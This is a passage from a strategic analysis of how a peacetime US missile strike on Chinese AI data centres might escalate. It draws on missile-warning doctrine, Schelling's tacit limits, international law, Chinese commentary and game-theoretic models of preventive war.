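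A 2013 Chinese military textbook, which Cheng quotes, allows launching on warning only after "truly ascertaining" that the enemy has fired nuclear missiles at China. If Chinese officers followed that standard, the strike on the data centres should not cause a nuclear launch, because no satellite or radar can show that a glider is carrying a nuclear warhead. But the textbook is not an order, and the 2020 edition no longer mentions launching on warning.

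Analysts also disagree about how carefully China would check a warning. The United States requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Korda thinks that, if the Pentagon is right about China's satellites and radars, China is developing a system that works much like the American and Russian ones. Richter and Tom agree that China has the equipment, but they think it probably lacks a firm rule for confirming an attack. In their reading, Chinese researchers want to merge data from several sensors into one verdict, often with AI, and value speed highly. They cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about missing something real, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms.

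Much of this evidence comes from published research, which might not reveal a secret military procedure. Richter and Tom say the question is difficult to judge with high confidence. Even without a firm rule, a launch would not necessarily follow. In the glider case, a system that merged its data could treat the lack of radar detections as evidence against an intercontinental missile attack.

A second sensor mainly guards against false alarms, such as when a satellite registers solar glare as a launch. Here the American missiles are real, so even if China's radars confirmed them, its leaders would be more certain of an attack but would know no more about the warheads.

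The United States would have the same problem as a target. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes 2026) describes American warning procedures from 2011, which the military may since have replaced. Under these procedures, warning of a missile attack on North America has to be unambiguous. For attacks on American forces overseas, commanders accept more false reports in return for speed, because shorter-range missiles arrive within minutes. Warning of a strike on data centres in the United States would therefore have to meet the stricter standard. But according to the Pentagon, China has fielded a conventionally armed version of its DF-27 missile, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. If China fired one at a data centre on American soil, every sensor might correctly detect a long-range missile, but the president would still not know whether its warhead was nuclear.

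Dual-capable missiles, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, make this worse. Crews can quickly switch China's DF-26 between the two, and Cheng cites a 2024 estimate of about 216 launchers, half of them with a nuclear mission. Indian leaders who saw DF-26s heading for a data centre could not tell whether they came from the launchers with a nuclear mission. Cruise missiles can raise the same doubt. Richter and Tom quote a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that nobody can tell a conventional Tomahawk from a nuclear one after launch, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons preemptively. However, Chinese military writings treat detecting cruise missiles as a job for air and missile defence, and do not link it to a nuclear counterstrike.

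Peace also makes a nuclear attack less believable. Most of the launches a warning crew sees in peacetime are tests or space launches. On 6 July 2026, for instance, China fired a missile, probably from a submarine, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). A crew that detected a single American launch might first assume it was a test. If it saw forty missiles heading inland, it could hardly believe that for long, but its superiors could still ask why anyone would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and no dispute under way.

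Shared computing could bring back the original form of the mechanism. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes how armed forces may connect AI-enabled systems to nuclear command and control, though it is unclear how far the United States will do so. If one of the three data centres also analysed satellite data for China's nuclear warning system, an attack on it would be an attack on nuclear command and control, whether or not Washington knew. The essay suggests that nuclear powers might eventually agree, openly or tacitly, not to interfere in certain ways with AI linked to nuclear forces, but to comply, an attacker would still have to know which buildings housed it.

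Preparations for the strike could also be misread. The United States would probably hack into networks around the data centres beforehand to find out what they contained. After the strike, Chinese investigators who found American code in a network shared with the armed forces would have good reason to mistake it for sabotage. Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* describes this kind of confusion.

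Misinterpreted warning therefore survives as a mechanism for some weapons and targets, mostly in the minutes between detection and impact. It is most dangerous when gliders or dual-capable ballistic missiles are heading towards nuclear sites. Undetected cruise missiles give no warning to misinterpret. But Chinese leaders would learn from an undetected attack that their sensors could also miss a conventional attack on their nuclear forces, which might frighten them more than losing the data centres.

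### Does low readiness make the strike safer?

The strike on AI infrastructure causes no nuclear losses, so any pressure to use nuclear weapons would have to come from fear of the next attack. That fear is a form of crisis instability, and it would depend partly on how ready and how exposed China's nuclear forces were in peacetime.

China has traditionally stored its warheads, missiles and launchers separately. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes the arsenal as still on low alert, although some missile battalions rotate into a ready-to-launch status. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 600 warheads. Cheng reports that in 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that about 24 Chinese warheads were mounted on missiles.

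The number may have grown since. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles, but Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate this. A loaded silo might also hold a missile without a warhead.

Low readiness would help in the first hour. A crew cannot fire a nuclear missile in ten minutes if the warhead is stored some distance away. The American missiles would land and turn out to be conventional while the crew was still fetching it. Under launch on warning, by contrast, Chinese leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate, according to one estimate Cheng cites.

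Separate storage also makes unauthorised use very unlikely, because officers have no warheads at hand to fire. Cheng thinks that Xi Jinping, who has centralised power and doubts the reliability of his armed forces, would hesitate to delegate launch authority in advance. Russia is said to retain Perimeter, a semi-automated system that can pass launch authority down the chain of command. The Modern War Institute essay describes it as a response to a nuclear strike that has cut off the leadership, a condition that strikes on three data centres would not meet.

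The argument against low readiness is that forces at rest are easier to destroy. A model in *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles would survive a first strike, even if China filled its new silos with armed missiles over the next decade. China also keeps only one of its six missile submarines continually deployed. CSIS adds that accurate American cruise missiles could be about as lethal to the silos. If that is right, learning that the forty missiles were conventional would not fully reassure Beijing, because the next conventional attack could be aimed at its deterrent, though such an attack would take many more than forty missiles.

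Chinese leaders would thus have good reason to quickly move mobile missiles out of their bases, send submarines to sea and fit warheads. American satellites would probably see much of this. Weeks into a war, China would already have dispersed its missiles, and Washington would have grown used to it. If an American attack came in peacetime, China would make all these changes within a day or two, and they would look much the same whether it was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. Cheng cites the danger of raising alert levels during a crisis as one reason the United States keeps its own missiles ready to launch.

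The Atlantic Council issue brief *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes that exposed forces create strong pressure to use them. It calls the choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them a false dilemma, because a threatened state has many better options than starting a nuclear war. It also notes that states have attacked dual-capable systems without causing a nuclear war. This is persuasive about China's first meeting, since leaders whose forces are intact can wait. But one of the better options is dispersing the missiles, which would alarm Washington. The past attacks show that a strike on a dual-capable system need not lead to nuclear use, but they are weaker evidence of how a government would act if it had just suffered a surprise attack and expected another.

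Low readiness probably makes the first hour safer but the following days more dangerous. Panda and Acton argue that the risk of unintentional nuclear escalation in a war is lowest when both sides are convinced that their nuclear forces would survive. By that standard, China would be better off with forces that are hard to destroy and slow to launch, such as submarines that stay hidden at sea with orders to wait.

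China's present forces have some of the drawbacks of both high and low readiness. According to Defence24, the Rocket Force now keeps part of the arsenal on continuous alert, so a few crews might be able to act on a mistaken warning, while most of the force remains exposed. The warning system has perhaps three satellites, so the loss of one could leave the whole system blind. If a satellite happened to fail on the day of the strike, Chinese leaders might well conclude that the United States had disabled it.

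### Washington's own window

The damage-limitation window does not apply to the strike as Washington planned it, because the United States is the attacker and its sensors are untouched.

But China's dispersal could create a similar pressure. Missiles are easier to destroy in their bases than on the road, so American commanders would see their chances of limiting the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack shrink by the hour. That would matter only if the president believed nuclear war was near, because otherwise attacking China's nuclear forces would start the war whose damage the attack was meant to limit.

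In a long conventional war, such a belief can develop over weeks. After the strike on the data centres, it would have to form within days, based mainly on Chinese precautions that the United States had itself provoked. American leaders would know how limited their strike had been, so they should find it plausible that the precautions were defensive. They would be less likely to do so if they had expected China to accept the strike quietly.

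The window could open as Acton described if China were the attacker and the American data centres also processed data for tracking mobile missiles or guiding interceptors. The opening strike would then have reduced the United States' ability to limit damage. But American leaders would feel pressure to act at once only if they expected further losses and thought a nuclear war was likely.

The table applies these verdicts to an opening strike that hits only data centres.

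| Mechanism | Wartime condition | Status from peace | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of nuclear forces | Weeks of attacks on forces that include nuclear ones | Drops out | A wider war that reaches submarines, missiles or their bases |
| Fog of war | Damaged sensors and communications | Changes form: the facts are fairly clear, the motive is not | Attacks on networks, or outages that spread from the data centres |
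| Offensive military preferences | Large campaigns that civilian leaders rarely examine closely | Absent from a narrow plan | Added attacks on air defences, air bases or command centres |
| Pessimism about the attacker's aims | Accumulating losses and open hostility | Survives, because no war explains the attack | Already present; further strikes would strengthen it |
| Misinterpreted warning | Attacks on dual-use warning or communications systems | Survives in part, mostly between detection and impact | Flight paths towards nuclear sites, dual-capable missiles or shared networks |
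| Crisis instability | Nuclear losses or damaged sensors, with forces on alert | Weak in the first hours, stronger during dispersal | Signs of a second attack, or the loss of a warning satellite |
| Damage-limitation window | Continuing loss of sensors and a belief that nuclear war is near | Closed at first | Rapid dispersal by the target, if the attacker thinks nuclear war is near |
| Unauthorised use | Delegated authority and cut communications | Very unlikely | Warheads fitted to missiles and launch authority delegated in a later crisis |

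## Crossing from peace into war as a source of escalation

An opening strike on data centres in China could start a war even if it damaged no missiles, submarines or radars. China's leaders would have to decide how to respond to an attack on their territory, and the American president would then have to decide how to respond to them. Each side might choose force while hoping that the other would stop.

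### Lines that both sides can see

Governments at war often refrain from actions they could take, even when they haven't negotiated any limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how this happens, using puzzles in which people had to coordinate their choices without talking. In one puzzle, two commanders each chose a line on a map for their troops to occupy. The troops would clash if the lines overlapped or left much empty ground between them. More than half of the players chose a river on the map, and the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. Players could coordinate on the river because each could expect the other to think of it.

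Schelling thought that limits in war depend on the same kind of guesswork, so they have to differ in kind from the alternatives. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other, although Japan used it in China. An enemy can recognise a rule of "no gas" at once, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the coast and the river on the northern border helped to confine the fighting, and both sides could tell atomic weapons from all others. A state may accept a limited defeat to preserve such a rule, because if it breaks the rule, the two sides may not find another in time to stop the war from widening.

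The United States and China have long observed one of the clearest rules of this kind: neither attacks the other's territory. Schelling wrote of the strait between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland that an attack across water signals the end of the tacit agreement, and the same reasoning applies to missiles that cross the Pacific. Even if an attacker used small warheads, struck at night when few people were at work, and stopped after three buildings, Chinese leaders could not tell where the next attack would stop, because these are limits of degree.

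### Wars that leaders order without having wanted them

The political scientist Alexander George, who studied how crises escalate, used "inadvertent war" to mean a war that leaders authorise during a crisis although neither side wanted one when the crisis began. Scheideler (2013), in *Inadvertent War*, calls the idea counter-intuitive, since war is so costly that two governments that both prefer peace should be able to avoid it. George and his colleagues examined the Crimean War, the outbreak of the First World War, the fighting between the United States and China in Korea, the Suez war of 1956 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

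George studied how wars break out, while Posen studied how nuclear weapons might come to be used in a war already under way. George saw a tension between military logic, which favours speed and surprise, and diplomacy, which needs pauses so that each side can see what the other has done and reply. A surprise attack on data centres leaves no such pause before the first explosion, though there may be one afterwards.

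A strike on a data centre does not fit George's definition exactly, because one government has chosen force from the start. But that government may not want a war, and the government it attacks probably doesn't either. If a war follows, leaders on both sides will have ordered the steps that led to it.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers authorising them. This objection counts against the fear of accidental war more than against George's idea, since policymakers do authorise the wars he calls inadvertent. The article also points out that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high, which counts against the view that a strike on data centres would almost automatically lead to war.

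### The pressure to answer

A threat to defend one's own country needs little explanation. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that people expect armed forces to defend their homeland, even if the effort is futile. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first worked out whether this was the right policy. Britain's declaration of war over Poland was different, because Britain could have chosen otherwise.

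The same expectation could push Chinese leaders into retaliating. They could not hide the attack for long, because residents would film the explosions and commercial satellites would photograph the ruins. If they did nothing, they might fear that the United States would bomb the next site too, or would attack the mainland more readily in a dispute over Taiwan. In Schelling's example from ordinary bargaining, someone who demands 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and plausibly stop there, but if he goes to 49, the other side will expect him to keep retreating. A state's border is the obvious place to make a stand, and the missiles would already have crossed it. If China retaliated and its missiles landed on American soil, the president would face the same expectation.

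However, leaders do not always retaliate. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and American policymakers held off on retaliating, according to the MIT Center for International Studies article. Some states have also chosen not to retaliate after air strikes on their nuclear facilities. Leaders may fear that one small loss will lead to a series of larger ones, but such fears have often proved wrong.

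The Cuban example is only a partial guide, since the aircraft was over a third country and the two governments were already exchanging proposals to end the crisis. But it shows that a government can lose lives to a rival's deliberate attack and still delay retaliating. Chinese leaders under pressure to retaliate could also choose how strongly to do so. They could restrict exports that American industry needs, sabotage American computer networks, or hit one remote military facility. The smaller the response that they could present at home as sufficient, the less likely a war would be.

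### An attack with no war to explain it

Chinese leaders could not attribute a peacetime strike to an ongoing war, so they would ask why the United States was willing to risk war with a nuclear power. An honest American reply might alarm them further, because Washington would have to say that advanced AI could give China a decisive advantage and that the United States would not allow that.

Chinese leaders could take the strike as part of a plan to keep their country permanently weaker. A demand for territory ends once one side hands it over, but a demand that China stay behind in AI has no obvious end, because AI contributes to industry, science and the armed forces. Leaders who saw the strike this way would expect restraint only to delay the next demand, and they might prefer to fight now.

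The American missiles spared China's radars, air bases and command posts, which counts against this inference. Washington could also make a narrow demand, such as an inspected limit on the size of training runs, and offer to accept the same limit itself. Such an offer would be hard to reconcile with a plan for lasting domination.

Chinese leaders might still not believe the offer. It would come the morning after a surprise attack that the American armed forces had spent months preparing while diplomats carried on normal business. The undamaged radars would be better evidence of limited aims than anything the diplomats could say, but they would be evidence only about the first attack.

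### No limits from earlier fighting

After a few weeks of war, each side has seen what the other leaves alone. It may have noticed that the enemy bombs ports but not cities, or that enemy aircraft turn back at a certain border. The United States and China have had no such experience in peacetime. They do have a rule against attacking each other's territory, but the opening strike breaks it.

China would then have to choose targets without knowing which ones Washington would regard as comparable. Striking a data centre in Virginia would match the target but put missiles on American soil. Striking an air base in Japan would avoid American soil but involve another country. Sinking a warship would avoid both problems but might kill hundreds of people.

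Schelling thought that retaliating where the provocation occurred helps to preserve limits, because the first attack has already defined an area. Retaliating elsewhere makes it harder for the attacker to see what limits the victim is proposing. He added that limits are doubly difficult to find if the victim cannot tolerate those implied by the attack. China faces this problem because the American strike implies that conventional missiles may hit AI sites in China while the United States remains untouched. No Chinese government could accept this as a rule.

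The target category is also vague. Global Times, reacting to the CNAS report, warned that an attacker could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a strategic threat. An advanced AI programme does depend on all of these, although the newspaper had a political reason to make the category sound as wide as possible. An attacker that began with three data centres could later add the power plants that supply them and the factories that make their chips without changing its stated aim.

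On the other hand, the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons would survive the strike as a conspicuous limit, as clear as it was in Korea. Symmetry might provide another limit, since a Chinese attack on three American data centres would be easy to recognise as an answer in kind. Washington and Beijing could also talk by telephone and through their embassies, unlike the players in Schelling's puzzles, who could not communicate. Schelling thought that even negotiators who can talk tend to settle on the obvious solution, so communication would help most if the two governments could point to one.

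The risk of escalation is greatest in the first exchange or two, when each side is guessing what the other will see as a response in kind. If the fighting pauses after that, the exchange may have established some limits. States could also reduce this guesswork by agreeing on measures in advance.

### Rebuilding and the next strike

Missiles can destroy buildings, chips and power equipment, but most of the engineers would survive, as would designs stored elsewhere, so China could rebuild. According to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, across all regions of China. Three sites would be little more than 1 per cent of that number, although the centres differ greatly in size and many may be unsuitable for training the most advanced systems.

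If the United States bombed China to stop it from building a powerful AI system, it would have the same reason to bomb again once China had rebuilt. Chinese leaders could foresee this from the first day, and might spread their computing over more sites, put some of it underground and surround the rest with air defences. The United States would then need a larger second attack, and might have to destroy the air defences first. Each side could also see that waiting favoured the other. The United States would want to strike before China had finished its defences, and China would want to retaliate before the United States had prepared another attack.

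A series of strikes makes a settlement harder to reach. A war over AI has no front line, so the two sides could not stop at a river or an old border, as armies can in a war over territory. A ceasefire would leave China free to rebuild unless it accepted limits on its AI programme. Washington would have to get a government it had just bombed to accept those limits, or give up the aim of its attack.

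But the attacker may not need a series of strikes. If American leaders expect their own companies to reach AGI within a year, delaying China by eighteen months could be enough, and China might struggle to replace advanced chips that it can't manufacture in quantity. American leaders may also decide against further strikes after the first, especially if the response is worse than they expected. The case for repeated strikes is therefore stronger if the attacker wants to keep China behind indefinitely than if it wants to win a race that it thinks is nearly over. Chinese leaders would find it hard to know which goal the United States had, so they might prepare for a series of strikes that it did not intend.

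### From a conventional war to a nuclear crisis

Retaliation could bring back the conditions of the classical theory. Suppose that on the second day China fires conventional missiles at American air bases in Japan and on Guam. On the third day, American commanders ask permission to destroy the launchers before they can fire again. Some are DF-26 launchers with a nuclear mission, and American aircraft must destroy radars and command posts to reach them. China could lose nuclear forces to a campaign with conventional aims, as Posen feared for the Soviet Union. It could also misread attacks on sensors and communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which is Acton's concern.

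The probability of nuclear use by this route is the probability that the strike causes a war multiplied by the probability that the war leads to nuclear use, and formal models can assign numbers to both. People can therefore agree that a strike would very probably start a war and still disagree about the nuclear danger. Anyone who thinks inadvertent nuclear escalation is extremely unlikely in a major war between China and the United States should also think it unlikely after a strike on data centres. Even without nuclear use, however, the war could kill a great many people.

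The two stages may overlap. China would probably move its mobile missiles out of their bases after the first attack, so the war would begin with some nuclear forces already on alert. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* points out that malware could also spread by accident from systems that support conventional operations to nuclear-related ones. American code placed in Chinese networks to prepare the strike on the data centres could still be there when the war began.

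### The gap between cyber and physical attack

If missiles are dangerous because they cross an obvious line, a government might prefer to ruin a rival's AI system with a cyberattack. This would reduce the risk of escalation only if the rival's leaders treated the two kinds of attack differently even when the damage was similar. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) describe two views on this. On the effects-based view, a state reacts to the damage it has suffered. On the means-based view, the kind of weapon also matters, so there can be a firebreak between cyber and conventional force.

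The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with a survey of the American public. The survey used nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant, pairing each type of weapon (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout) (Schneider 2018). Respondents said whether they would support air strikes in retaliation. This design let Schneider compare reactions to different weapons while holding the result constant. In 2019 she and Sarah Kreps reported that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even if they thought the damage was comparable.

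This supports the idea of a firebreak, at least in American public opinion. It is weaker evidence about Chinese leaders, who would decide in private, have better information about the damage and may think that the attacker is trying to hold their country back. A power plant also differs from an AI programme because people can see that electricity has come back on, whereas leaders might never be sure that a system was free of tampering after a cyberattack on a training run.

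Other research disagrees on whether cyber operations make escalation more likely. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, used simulations and surveys and concluded that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond in a crisis without using military force. By contrast, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities create new ways for a crisis between great powers to become a conventional conflict. Both could be right about different moments. Launching a cyberattack may satisfy a government that wants to respond without military force, while discovering hostile code in a military network may frighten a government that expects to be bombed.

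The firebreak makes sabotaging AI infrastructure safer than bombing it, and so may encourage governments to try sabotage first. If the sabotage fails, or if the target rebuilds the system on an isolated network, the attacking government has shown how much it fears the programme and has only more dangerous options left. An attack could also be hard to place on either side of the firebreak. For example, malware that disabled a data centre's cooling and started a fire would be a cyberattack that caused physical destruction.

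### Armed attack in international law

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with few exceptions. One exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter doesn't define an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their scale and effects distinguish them from lesser uses.

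A strike by forty missiles on three data centres would qualify as an armed attack on almost any reading. China could then lawfully use force in self-defence, provided that the force was necessary and proportionate. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits this but does not require it, so China could also choose to protest or impose sanctions instead. We therefore cannot predict whether a state will respond with force just from knowing that the legal threshold has been crossed.

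The United States would have a weak legal case for the strike. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, but a preventive strike is made before an attack is imminent. American lawyers might argue that a sufficiently powerful AI system would itself be an imminent danger, but that argument would stretch the idea of an armed attack to cover a capability that China had not yet built.

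China's legal position would depend partly on whether it expected more strikes. Most lawyers distinguish self-defence from punishment for an attack that is over. If Washington announced that it would strike again whenever China rebuilt, Beijing could easily argue that it needed force to prevent further attacks. That argument would be weaker if Washington convincingly said that it had finished. The prospect of repeated strikes would give China both a military reason and a legal justification to keep fighting.

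Collective self-defence could widen the conflict. If China hit American bases in Japan, Japan would also have suffered an armed attack and could fight with American help. According to the European Leadership Network, NATO has declared that a cyberattack on an ally could trigger its collective defence clause, but the allies seem not to have seriously discussed how severe the attack would have to be.

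Many governments judge cyberattacks by whether their effects resemble those of a physical attack. This is close to the effects-based view, but the Americans Kreps and Schneider surveyed also cared about the means. A state could therefore have a legal right to answer sabotage with missiles but little public support for doing so. Even the legal position is uncertain for a ruined training run, because the attacker might have destroyed a year of work without damaging any machines.

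### Chinese reactions in September 2026

Chinese leaders have given no precise public answer to the question of how they would respond to a strike on their data centres. But Chinese commentators have responded to the CNAS report and to Jacob Stokes's comments on it in early September 2026. The most specific reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times with a large following on Chinese social media. On 4 September, Hu (2026) argued in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation.

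Hu would have China first strike American military bases and American-run data centres in the Asia-Pacific, but he did not think this would be enough. If the United States hit data centres on Chinese soil, he wrote, China must also hit targets on American soil, and he suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. He put its cost at a few hundred million yuan, which he thought China could easily afford. He also called for China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads deployed and ready for use as soon as possible.

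His reasoning includes two of the mechanisms. The first is the pressure to respond, in its simplest form. He feared that the United States might attack if it judged that China would not respond with military force. The second is the inference that the other side's aims are unlimited, which he drew before any attack had happened. He saw a possible strike as part of a wider effort to preserve American hegemony, and mentioned American actions towards Venezuela and over ports on the Panama Canal.

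The proposed missile would create its own danger because American sensors could not show that its warhead was conventional. Hu wanted to use the launch to show Washington that attacks on the Chinese homeland would bring attacks on the American one, but for about half an hour the president might have to consider the possibility that the missile was nuclear. In this scenario, the nuclear risk would arise during the first round of retaliation rather than after a long conventional war.

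Hu's article is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do. He wrote as a retired journalist and private citizen, and noted that officials on neither side discuss such scenarios in public. He also had a reason to overstate the response, because he wanted to make a strike unthinkable. He said that he did not want war and that firmness would help prevent one.

Global Times was less specific, naming no target, weapon or threshold. It compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. The newspaper is state-owned, so its reaction is a slightly better guide to the official mood than one retired editor's post, but it is not official doctrine. A commentary on the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), added that a think-tank report is not a US government decision and that competition in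 technology is no reason to declare war.

A TechRadar writer with no part in Chinese politics also thought that bombing the data centres would effectively be a declaration of war. If commentators with such different loyalties recognise the same threshold, an attacker could hardly expect Chinese leaders to overlook it. But deciding how to respond when someone crosses it is harder, and Hu spoke only for himself on that question.

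The foreign ministry was milder a few days later in a separate dispute, over American agencies' accusation that Chinese companies were systematically copying American AI models. Its spokesperson Mao Ning called for cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She was not answering a question about strikes, so her tone is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to one. Official silence about strikes isn't a sign of tolerance either. Schelling noted that a government may avoid discussing how to keep a war limited, because an opponent that expects an unlimited war will be more reluctant to start one.

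## What formal models say about striking from peace

A government that considers bombing a rival's data centres has to guess what the rival would do with advanced AI in a few years and how it would immediately respond to an attack. Game theorists model choices like this, in which each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Their models can show which beliefs would make an attack look sensible, and how a small error in those beliefs could make it disastrous. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates for the United States or China.

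### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. He thought a declining state's preventive motive was not enough to explain war, because the state could use its current strength to get a good deal instead.

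Suppose a leading state and a rising state are dividing something worth 100 this year and 300 over the following years. If they fight now, the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 in the war. The leader can expect 230 from fighting (60 per cent of 400, minus 10), and the rising state can expect 150. A deal that gave the leader 240 and the rising state 160 would be better for both.

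But the leader can collect at most 100 this year, so the rising state would have to hand over another 140 later. By then the rising state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war over the remaining 300. It could expect 230 from fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for the 160 that the old deal left it. The leader can foresee that keeping the peace would leave it with at most 170 (100 now and 70 later), so it attacks.

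The rising state may be sincere when it offers the deal, but nobody could hold it to its word once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars, where a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, and preemptive attacks, where a state that could win by surprise cannot credibly promise not to try.

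The leader attacks in this example partly because the losses from war are small. If each side's losses exceeded 40, the leader would do better to keep the peace, even though its rival would still grow stronger. Another reason is that the leader is certain the balance will shift. If it saw only an even chance of a shift, keeping the peace would be worth up to 230, the same as fighting.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the problem to the United States, which might acquire very powerful AI well before other countries. American leaders might promise not to use it to threaten another country's survival, but foreign leaders would have two reasons to doubt that promise. A penalty that restrains the United States today, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial compared with the gains from total dominance. The officials who made the promise might also leave office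 or change their minds.

Patell and Guest think such a promise would be hard to make credible if everyone were certain that the United States would gain this power. It would be easier if foreign governments doubted that AI could provide such dominance, that the United States was about to get it, or that Washington would use it against them. A government with those doubts is closer to the even-chance case, and partial reassurance might be enough to keep it from attacking.

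Two states might also fight over a lead in AGI because it looks like a prize they cannot share. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Fearon that this explanation is less convincing, because states can usually compromise on other issues and could even draw lots for the prize.

### Attacking a state that may not be arming

The rising state in the example grows stronger whatever anyone does, as a state might through economic growth. An AGI project is different, because a government can decide whether to pursue or permit it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) models a state that chooses whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails.

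If a rival might not detect a state's investment in arms, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack on inconclusive evidence, sometimes against a state that was not arming at all. Debs and Monteiro found that such mistakes become more likely as preventive war becomes more effective, and they illustrated this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

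The MAIM proposal relies on something close to the transparent case, since states can deter a bid for AI dominance only if they would notice one. Satellite photographs of data centres cannot show what engineers are training inside. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by RAND's Michael Mazarr, argues that nobody would know when a rival's programme had reached the dangerous point, and that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

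The political scientist Sarah Kreps also thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Debs and Monteiro's result supports the case for transparency but not for speed, because a faster race would leave a government less time to check ambiguous evidence before deciding whether to attack.

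### How a strike can look worthwhile and be a mistake

Suppose a government expects to lose 40 from a rival's AI project, and thinks that bombing the data centres has a 0.5 chance of averting the loss. The strike is then worth 20. If the government would lose 100 in a war with the rival, the strike is worthwhile only when the chance of war is below 0.2. If the government puts that chance at 0.1, the expected loss from war is 10 and the strike looks worthwhile. If the chance is really 0.3, the expected loss is 30 and the strike is a mistake.

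The government reasoned correctly from what it believed, but it misjudged how the target would respond, as reflected in the gap between 0.1 and 0.3. A resulting war would therefore be inadvertent escalation in RAND's broad sense.

Even if these errors average out across governments, the governments that strike will tend to be those that have underestimated the danger. Suppose three governments each face a true chance of war of 0.3, but estimate it at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their estimates are right on average, but only the first government thinks the risk is low enough to attack.

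The value of 20 may also be too high. If the rival's project has only an even chance of succeeding, the strike is worth 10 and makes sense only if the chance of war is below 0.1. A successful strike might also only postpone the loss. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a quantitative model of attacks on computing hardware, found that even extensive attacks would delay AI development by only a handful of years.

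A government might therefore have to strike more than once. Suppose it needs three strikes to have the same 0.5 chance of averting the loss, and each carries a 0.1 chance of war. The chance that at least one of them leads to war is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The expected loss from war is now about 27, which exceeds the expected gain of 20, even though the first strike seemed worthwhile to a government that considered it alone.

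### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments may also attack each other when neither expects to gain from war. Schelling's example in *The Strategy of Conflict* is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

The same problem can arise between two states whose forces are vulnerable to surprise attack. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state has the same payoffs.

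| | The other state waits | The other state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This state waits** | 0 | −100 |
| **This state attacks** | −40 | −70 |

If *p* is the chance that the other state attacks, waiting has an expected value of −100*p* and attacking has an expected value of −40(1 − *p*) − 70*p* = −40 − 30*p*. Attacking is better only if *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. Both states wait if each expects the other to wait, but both attack if each is convinced that the other will, although both would have preferred peace.

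The threshold depends on how vulnerable the forces are. If a state that struck first could destroy most of the enemy's weapons and lose 10 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 0.25. If both sides' forces could survive an attack, a state might lose 65 by striking first and 75 by being struck first, and the threshold would be about 0.93. Crisis instability, in the formal sense, is greatest when striking first makes a large difference to a state's losses.

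An attack in this game is a surprise attack on the other side's main forces, including its nuclear weapons. Bombing data centres does not destroy those forces, but it can change what the target believes about the next attack.

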